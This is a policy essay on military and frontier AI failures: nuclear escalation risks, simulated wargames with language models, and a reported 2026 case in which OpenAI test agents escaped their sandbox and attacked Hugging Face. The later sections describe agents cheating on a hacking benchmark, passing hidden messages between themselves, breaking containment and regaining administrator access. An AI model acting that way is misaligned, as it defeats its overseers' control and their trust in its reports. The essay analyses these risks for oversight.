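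Older automated weapons failed in much the same way in service. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 2003 Patriot batteries destroyed a British and an American jet. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group had left faults in its identification system essentially unaddressed for weeks beforehand.

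### Recoverable for whom

A parent in Minab could fairly object to calling the failure recoverable. Palantir improved its program and the Pentagon can correct its database, but more than 150 people are dead. On this view, "recoverable" describes the weapon and its owner, and it lets the people who made the mistake decide when it is over. The victims had no say in whether the United States should accept the risk of fielding the system, and they do not benefit when it improves.

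Defenders of adoption can answer that they mean only that the failure ended and that people could keep it from happening again, which would not be true of an AI system that resisted correction. The word applies to Minab only in that sense, but the difference matters when comparing the two strategies because a failure that continues will keep harming people.

However, the failure is recoverable only if the Pentagon's correction prevents similar strikes on other schools, and the public can't judge that while the report stays secret. Repairing the database also doesn't settle who was responsible. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". After the Belgrade bombing, the United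 States apologised and paid compensation to the victims' families, and relations with China recovered, but the loss to the dead journalists' families was permanent.

Minab also gives a sense of how many deaths a defender of adoption might have to accept. A strike based on one outdated entry killed more than 150 people, in a campaign that struck over 13,000 targets. Anyone who calls the failures of fielded AI recoverable has to be willing to call this one recoverable, and to say how often it could happen before they changed their mind.

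### Failures that nobody reports

The public record includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how often failures are noticed. If 100 wrongful strikes occurred and investigators or journalists discovered 30, the public record would include only those 30. The Minab strike became known because the building was a school, the dead were mostly children, and analysts could identify the missile from its fragments. If the same kind of outdated entry led to a strike that killed a family of four in an isolated house, the failure might never be recorded.

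Governments can widen the gap in public information. According to 72news.ru's summary of *The Atlantic*, Hegseth barred the Pentagon from assisting congressional visits to the war zone without his approval, and his press conferences stopped after early May. Journalists have filled part of the gap. *The New York Times* investigated a drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, that killed three civilians in July 2026. Outsiders need to know whether a person or a program chose the target in such an attack, but the wreckage may not show this, and the force that launched the drone has little reason to explain.

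The public record can also overstate the harm AI causes. Near-misses that officials catch quietly seldom become news, so AI failures look deadlier on average than they are. CNN's story is unusual because people talked about an operation that was never carried out. Reporters and databases may also attribute to AI what people did without it, as in the OECD's entry on Minab. Companies, however, have an incentive to attribute AI's failures to people.

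Researchers who count war deaths use a method that could estimate the number of missing cases. Suppose military investigators list 20 wrongful strikes that involved AI, journalists working independently list 15, and six strikes are on both lists. The journalists found six of the military's 20, or 30%. If their 15 are also 30% of all such strikes, the total is about 50, and about 21 are on neither list. The estimate would probably be too low, since a disaster as large as Minab is likely to appear on both lists and increase the overlap. But nobody can do the calculation unless the military publishes its list.

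The published cases are therefore good evidence that failures of fielded AI can be stopped, and that commanders can correct them when they choose to, but weak evidence of how often that happens. None of the failures reached nuclear forces, but a handful of cases can't show how rare such a failure would be.

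## How a military AI error could lead to nuclear war

Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the strike on Minab. China has them, so if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, two nuclear powers would have been in a confrontation that neither had planned. A drone's missiles limit what it can destroy, but not how the other side responds. If the other side has nuclear weapons, a small mistake could, at worst, lead both countries to use their entire arsenals.

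The possibility of nuclear war is the best argument that the harm from military AI failures has no upper limit. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) warns that a nuclear exchange could kill tens or even hundreds of millions of people. A program that mislabels a vehicle could be enough to start one if people then made a series of understandable decisions, even if no machine disobeyed anyone or had the authority to launch. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent through acts whose effect on the opponent nobody intended. Leaders might have only minutes to notice the mistake, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

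An error could affect nuclear forces in four ways. A conventional strike could hit sensors or communications that nuclear forces also use. A warning system could report an attack that isn't happening. Faster warfare could leave leaders too little time to think. And leaders could receive analysis through ordinary intelligence channels without knowing that AI had produced it.

### Strikes on shared systems

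Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry launch orders. Many of them also do ordinary military work. American early-warning satellites and radars can detect a nuclear attack and direct defences against conventional missiles. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. This overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear roles is called nuclear entanglement.

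Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, described two ways in which a strike on a shared system could lead to nuclear war. Suppose China is fighting a conventional war against the United States and attacks the satellites that would detect its ordinary missiles, so that they can get past American defences. American officials know that the same satellites would detect a nuclear launch, and may conclude that one is coming, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Even officials who don't expect an immediate nuclear attack may fear that they are losing the means to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles if the war turns nuclear later. They may then feel they have to act before this "damage-limitation window" closes, perhaps by bombing anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States did threaten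 nuclear retaliation for attacks on these systems.

American strikes on Russia or China could frighten them more directly, because both countries already worry that the United States could disarm them. Russia might respond to the loss of a radar by dispersing its mobile missiles or putting bombers on alert, and Washington could interpret these steps as preparation for an attack. If Russia lost its warning satellites, it might begin its missile launch sequence so that it could fire at very short notice. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but foreign experts doubt that it would keep that promise if its nuclear forces were under attack.

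AI could make such a strike more likely, though one could happen without it. Acton and colleagues note that some Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, so a program that recognises launchers in photographs may be unable to tell them apart. A program that ranks targets by their usefulness to the enemy would also place a shared radar near the top, unless someone had programmed it to treat nuclear systems differently.

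Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the theory that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles make nuclear escalation more likely. They argue that it depends on a false "use it or lose it" logic. A country that has lost some of its launchers gains little by firing the rest if it can still retaliate later, and firing them would invite its own destruction. They also argue that countries have often used such weapons in war without causing nuclear escalation.

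Recent wars give their argument some support. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and in June 2025 Ukraine destroyed several Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had no reason to see either attack as the start of a nuclear strike. The 2025 war between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, may be a closer case. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. He doesn't name the site, and it is unclear whether AI was involved. The fighting stopped within days, which is encouraging, but one short war is little evidence of what would happen in a longer one.

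Acton accepts part of the objection, saying in a preface added later that the United States cannot now destroy Russia's or China's ability to retaliate. He worries that leaders might be reluctant to stop trying, partly because they may not understand how likely the attempt is to fail. Kroenig and Massa give good reasons for not launching early, but the theory requires only that one frightened government launch for a bad reason.

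### A false warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

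The alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War. Nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. He couldn't order a launch, and the officers and leaders above him might also have doubted the warning. The episode is good evidence that an automated system can report a nonexistent attack with great confidence, but weaker evidence about how close the world came to war.

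Petrov's doubts were also statistically sound. Suppose a system raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when officers might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, the same alarm would have a 99% chance of being real. Although the equipment is equally reliable in both cases, an officer who trusted these estimates in the crisis would pass on a false alarm.

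AI could make a false warning either less likely or harder to question. There has never been a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a program on simulated ones. Such a program might work very well in tests and still fail because of an unusual reflection of light that nobody had simulated. Officers used to years of correct results would have less reason to doubt it than Petrov, who knew that his system was immature.

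### Less time to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take much less. After officers detect and confirm a launch, a president might have under ten minutes to respond before the first missiles land. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that in some crises leaders would have days or weeks.

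Narrow AI can shorten the time leaders have to decide, even if it isn't connected to a nuclear weapon. If software lets one army find and strike targets in minutes, its opponent has to worry that its radars and launchers will be destroyed before its leaders can meet. The opponent may respond by giving junior commanders more authority, or by preparing to launch as soon as it detects an attack. The first army can see these preparations, which leave it with less time to decide as well.

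Acton (2019) reported in *For Better or for Worse* that China appeared to be considering a policy of launching while under attack, probably as a temporary measure in a crisis. Under such a policy, any American strike on China's warning systems would be more dangerous, since Chinese leaders might fear losing weapons they had planned to fire on warning. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to speed up targeting in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation (Eurasia Review, *USSTRATCOM Commander*, 2026).

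Leaders short of time also depend more on the options their staff give them. Kimball warns that commanders may receive a list of responses written by an algorithm that leaves out the more inventive ways out of a crisis. A president with five minutes to decide is unlikely to think of options that aren't on the list.

### Analysis from outside the nuclear system

AI can influence a nuclear decision even if a government keeps it out of its nuclear systems. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more ordinary sensors, networks and databases pass or could pass information to them. For example, someone might use a chatbot to summarise ship movements and put a sentence from the summary in a regional assessment. Another officer might then include the assessment in a briefing on Chinese intentions, after everyone has forgotten that a chatbot was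 involved.

Shanahan thinks that language models may pose a more immediate risk than AI in the launch system itself, because they seem remote from nuclear weapons. Leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they see. The false report about the Chinese ship took this kind of path. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This would take little effort, but it would work only if people writing ordinary reports also disclosed their use of AI, since they may not know that their work will end up in a nuclear briefing.

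Writers disagree about whether AI is already used in nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. A year later Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Part of the disagreement is about which uses count. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds signs of AI in American nuclear maintenance, diagnostics and planning, and in testing for aircraft with nuclear roles. Most of these uses are far from a launch decision. She also found that China and India publish much less than the United States, so the lack of evidence about them isn't reassuring.

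### From a wrong label to a launch decision

In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, American forces are using AI to find mobile missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. The table follows one error through this scenario to show how the different dangers could combine. It also lists the person who could stop the error at each stage.

| What happens | Who could stop it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
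| A program labels a nuclear missile launcher as a conventional one | An analyst who checks which unit it belongs to | The two types look alike |
| The launcher goes onto a list of 300 targets | The officer who approves the list | There are only minutes for each target |
| A missile destroys the launcher and a command post beside it | Chinese commanders, by waiting for more information or asking Washington | A deliberate attack on China's nuclear forces would look the same |
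| China disperses its other nuclear launchers to protect them | Chinese leaders, by telling Washington that the move is defensive | Saying anything could help the Americans find the launchers |
| An AI summary of satellite pictures says that China is preparing a nuclear attack | The analyst, by reading the original intelligence | The summary is plausible, and the briefing is in ten minutes |
| The president orders conventional strikes on the dispersed launchers | The president or an adviser, by asking what the report is based on | The price of waiting could be an American city |
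| Chinese radars detect missiles heading for nuclear bases | The warning officer, by reporting that the type of warhead is unknown | After the earlier strike, the officer expects a nuclear attack |
| China's leaders consider launching before the missiles land | The leaders, by relying on the weapons that would survive | They are no longer sure that any would |

The vehicle-recognition program made one error, and the summary contained another. People made every decision, and most were reasonable given what they believed. Engineers could correct the program the next morning, but that would not reassure China about the launcher it had lost.

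A lot would also have to go wrong for this scenario to happen. Chinese leaders would have to break their promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or believe that the incoming missiles were nuclear. They would also have to doubt that their submarines and remaining launchers could retaliate.

Eight chances to stop the sequence can give much less protection than they appear to if they are not independent. In the table, they are not, because the destruction of the launcher affects how both governments interpret everything that follows. If each person independently had an 80% chance of stopping the sequence, it would get through all eight about once in 390,000 times. But if the same false picture misled everyone in one crisis in ten, and cut each person's chance of stopping the sequence to 20%, it would get through about once in 60 times. These figures are only illustrative and do not estimate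 how often the first error would occur.

### What simulated crises have found

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight fictional countries in a simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and compared their play with that of teams simulated by language models. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented. Two staff officers who described the same crisis differently could therefore receive different advice from a model.

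Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intended action. They then chose their actions at the same time, and could depart from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender through conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Payne described the options in words without numbers, so the models had to work out for themselves which were more dangerous.

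Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

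In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made the opponent back down.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, the result gives some reason to worry about AI advice in a crisis where time is short.

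The games also included accidents, in which a rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and only the affected player knew it was a mistake. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, both by GPT-5.2, according to the main text of the paper, although some of its footnotes describe both as deliberate. The model had already escalated most of the way, choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned each into a full exchange.

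### From the game to real command

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders have advisers who object, officers who may hesitate, and families who would be among the dead. Payne's games had a winner and caused no real deaths. He gave one of the two countries a risk-taking leader, which may have encouraged the models to play boldly. The models may also have been role-playing, as they can in any test that resembles fiction.

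The sample is also small. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out war in 14 games, but a model with a true rate of 19% would still have a 5% chance of that result. People didn't play the same games, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

The experiments can reveal faults in a model that might be used as an adviser. An officer who wants a model to list options for the president has reason to check whether it ever suggests a concession. None of the models Payne tested made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. In October 1962, American leaders argued for days over Soviet missiles in Cuba and ended the crisis partly by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey.

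### Promises of human control

The usual reply to these fears is that governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026 it said that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
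| Russia | In its 2026 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty it said that human judgement plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons |
| China | In 2024 it affirmed, with the United States, the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | In 2022 it promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | In 2022 it promised, with the United States and the United Kingdom, human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
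| India | In February 2026 it said that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control |
| Pakistan | It supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear states to endorse it |

India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). China's position has become vaguer. Saalman points out that China's November 2025 arms control paper referred to human control over "relevant weapon systems" and no longer named nuclear weapons.

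After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held talks in November 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

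These promises are worth having because they rule out the simplest disaster, a computer that launches on its own. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. But in the fictional war over Taiwan, a person made every decision from the target list to the launch, so the war could have happened even if both governments had kept their promises.

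The American and French promises cover both a decision and the information behind it, which would include the AI summary in the example. They don't specify how much a person has to do, so an analyst who reads the summary and presses "send" is arguably in the loop. According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the main nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

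Saalman notes that the United States requires "human control" in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" in conventional ones, which complicates matters for equipment that has both roles. The strike that began the Taiwan example was conventional.

Nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to accept international demands for human control of nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Three of the four had already promised much the same thing in their own words. Their votes suggest that they want to decide for themselves what the promise means, not necessarily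 that they intend to break it. At a meeting in late 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

More practical measures would address earlier steps towards nuclear war. Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that would lead towards nuclear escalation. Acton suggests making one senior official responsible for the risk, so that someone asks about shared radars before planners add them to a target list. Planners could also mark units that may have nuclear weapons in the targeting database, though, as the Minab strike showed, someone has to keep such records up to date. In 2018 Acton and colleagues found that officials in China and Russia generally did not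 consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. They argued that this belief makes such escalation more likely, because people who don't expect misunderstandings tend to put the worst interpretation on ambiguous events.

### Better warning

AI could also help prevent nuclear war. Early-warning systems already use partly automated methods to detect and track missiles, and AI could improve how officers process and verify the information, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Some Chinese researchers have made a similar case. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, described by Saalman, argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when they can't trust each other's intentions. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable detection would reduce misjudgements.

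During the 1983 alarm, a program that combined the satellite's data with ground radar and the position of the sun could have reported within seconds that the signal was probably a reflection, which would have given Petrov's superiors a reason to agree with him. AI could also give leaders more time to think. If a warning leaves twenty minutes to respond and staff need eight of them to analyse it, software that cuts the analysis to two minutes gives the leader six more.

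The time gained depends on what the other side does. If its own AI lets it strike six minutes faster, neither side has any extra time. Reconnaissance that reassures one government may also alarm its rival. For example, a satellite network that shows Washington that no attack is coming can also show it where China's launchers are. Shanahan warns that AI able to find a country's mobile launchers or submerged submarines would undermine its confidence that it could retaliate. That country might then be tempted to strike first.

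A warning system that used AI narrowly, with independent sensors to check it, could be safer than one without AI. Shanahan thinks AI would add clear value with little risk in warhead safety and security, but he concludes that the danger from much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweighs the benefits. That seems right for launch decisions, though he has less evidence that AI in warning systems would do more harm than good if people had time to question it.

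### How racing adds nuclear risk

Countries that race to build AGI still face these risks, because they still have armies and the race would probably speed up military AI as well. The race also adds dangers of its own. Fearon's doubts that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent are persuasive, but Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

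AI also makes it harder to judge who is ahead. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but tests of an AI model's abilities are imprecise, so both sides in a crisis could believe that they would win. A rival can at least watch narrow military AI in use, but it would have to guess the progress of a secret superintelligence project from the size of the buildings and their electricity use.

A government that expects to lose such a race might try to stop it by force. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, could keep the peace. They argued that a state would not make a bid for sole control of superintelligence if it expected its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres.

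The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates, while a government that wants to stop superintelligence has to attack beforehand, on uncertain evidence. Critics have asked how it would know when a project had become dangerous enough, since the crucial advance could be software that leaves no sign in satellite pictures. It could start an unnecessary war by attacking too early, or wait until an attack was pointless. If policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, the threat of attack may not be credible until the last moment, when a frightened government is most likely to make a mistake.

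Sabotage could also bring back the problem of shared systems, because armed forces increasingly run their AI on models from the companies that saboteurs would target. If China disabled a data centre to delay an American superintelligence project, it might also cut off tools that American commanders were using to follow Chinese forces. Washington could reasonably see this as the opening move of a war. Acton warned in 2018 that a government might mistake cyber espionage against its warning systems for a destructive attack. Espionage against AI laboratories, which would be the natural first step in a sabotage campaign, could be mistaken in the same way.

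The strongest defence of the proposal is that states may attack a rival's AI project whether or not anyone writes a theory about it. If so, they had better understand the danger beforehand, agree on what would provoke an attack and start with measures short of bombing. This is a good argument for talks between governments but a poor one for racing, because a race creates more moments when a state might feel the need to attack.

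An accident in a frontier laboratory could also create a crisis. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia, an American ally, could ask what had happened. But if the agent had entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its software or the American government was attacking them.

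Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but it has no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Its value depends on whether each side believes the other's explanation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command. If an American president called Xi to blame a runaway program for an attack, Xi would have to decide whether to believe an explanation that could also be used to excuse a deliberate one.

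## Whether frontier AI failures are still being caught and corrected

A foreign government would more easily believe that an AI attack was an accident if similar accidents were already on record, and several now are. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated computers meant to hold them and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI has published an account of the attack with dates, so outsiders can ask, as they would about the Minab strike, whether anything limited the damage, whether people noticed in time, and whether they could stop and correct the system.

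### An attack that grew out of a test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. A research model that the company never intended to release drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared software service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

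Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), there were about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Most of the agents had already obtained correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

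According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Nobody was hurt, and according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

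The agents got past the isolated test environment that OpenAI had set up to limit what they could do. The damage was still small because Hugging Face had its own defenders and the agents were only trying to pass a test. Unlike the number of missiles on a drone, this protection depended partly on the agents' aims, which were part of what had gone wrong.

The attack is also evidence of correlated failure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found little sign of in deployed systems. These agents were only in a test, but hundreds of copies of two models failed together by communicating with each other, unlike a fleet of drones running the same faulty program.

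### Four failures, dated

| Failure | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | 12 May | Late May, by one team; 27 June, by on-call staff | 5 July, for three days | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
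| An OpenAI research model reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | About two hours later | Late September |
| A security researcher's AI tool breaks into the software company WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | The copying had finished before anyone noticed | November |

The times for 20 September come from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November, and no court has tested them.

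Companies disclosed other cases long after they happened. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The Anadolu Agency dated the evaluations back to April, so Anthropic announced the breaches at least three months after the earliest evaluation. Anthropic found a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

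In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer. In one case, they found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that none of these incidents appeared to expose anything secret. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said separately that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. California's lawsuit also lists Australian government websites among those involved.

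The public record is probably far from complete. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents, though it had made only 27 public when the suit was filed. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and the undisclosed ones may be trivial. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

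### Seeing it and understanding it

The comparison between drone forces assumed that commanders would ground a faulty program after three days. OpenAI began to stop the tests behind the Hugging Face attack eight days after the break-in. The service that carried the unauthorised messages was shut down 54 days after the first message. At two wrongful engagements a day, a drone force would carry out six in three days, 16 in eight days and 108 in 54 days. Hugging Face's defenders ended the attack in about two and a half days without knowing where it came from.

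One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and had also seen agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the agents and their message board, and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. This happened to wipe the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know how much the board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents were back on the internet with a new board. Gruetzemacher warned about relaxing containment before removing the cause, which is almost exactly what happened here.

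For recovery, a failure counts as noticed only when someone who can stop the system understands what it is doing. By that standard, OpenAI noticed on 19 or 20 July. As late as 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The two sides in the lawsuit give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's own timeline, its alarm came first, on 19 July, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Independent evidence won't settle this, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the attack. OpenAI also chose the dates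 they could study and had the right to remove non-public information, though they say they noted any important removals.

The three-day figure that makes eight days look bad was an assumption. The wrong entry for the school in Minab stayed in the American targeting database for years before a missile strike exposed it. Armed forces have no track record of noticing faults faster than AI companies.

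OpenAI also appears to have become much quicker. In August it told its responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September, by California's account, it detected an escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours. If that alarm was one of the severe ones, people took four times as long to stop the run as the rule allowed. The agents in the July attack carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 300 actions in two hours.

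The WorkOS case had no such monitoring. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX when it began operating outside its test environment and copied customers' names, contact details and some of their correspondence. Five days later, a WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system. The researcher then came forward and said that it had been an accident and that he had deleted the data. He also gave WorkOS technical evidence, which an outside firm confirmed. If he hadn't come forward, the company might still be looking for a criminal. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to become as capable as its own soon, and nobody will be monitoring most of their users.

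Officials can also wrongly suspect AI of causing failures. After disruptions in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators instead attributed the disruptions to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A government that shut down its AI systems after every unexplained outage would soon stop taking warnings about AI seriously.

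### Stopping, and starting again

Once OpenAI's leaders understood what had happened, they could stop the agents. On 20 July the company shut down the service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down everything that used the research model and related models, and locked away the weights. On 29 July they found one more saved version still in use. OpenAI did not mention any agent resisting in its account of those days.

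But the agents had left material behind from their attacks, and on 19 July a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found it and used it to regain administrator access. The material could help a later model even if the first agents were no longer running. An operator who grounds a drone doesn't have to search the airfield for things the drone has hidden there.

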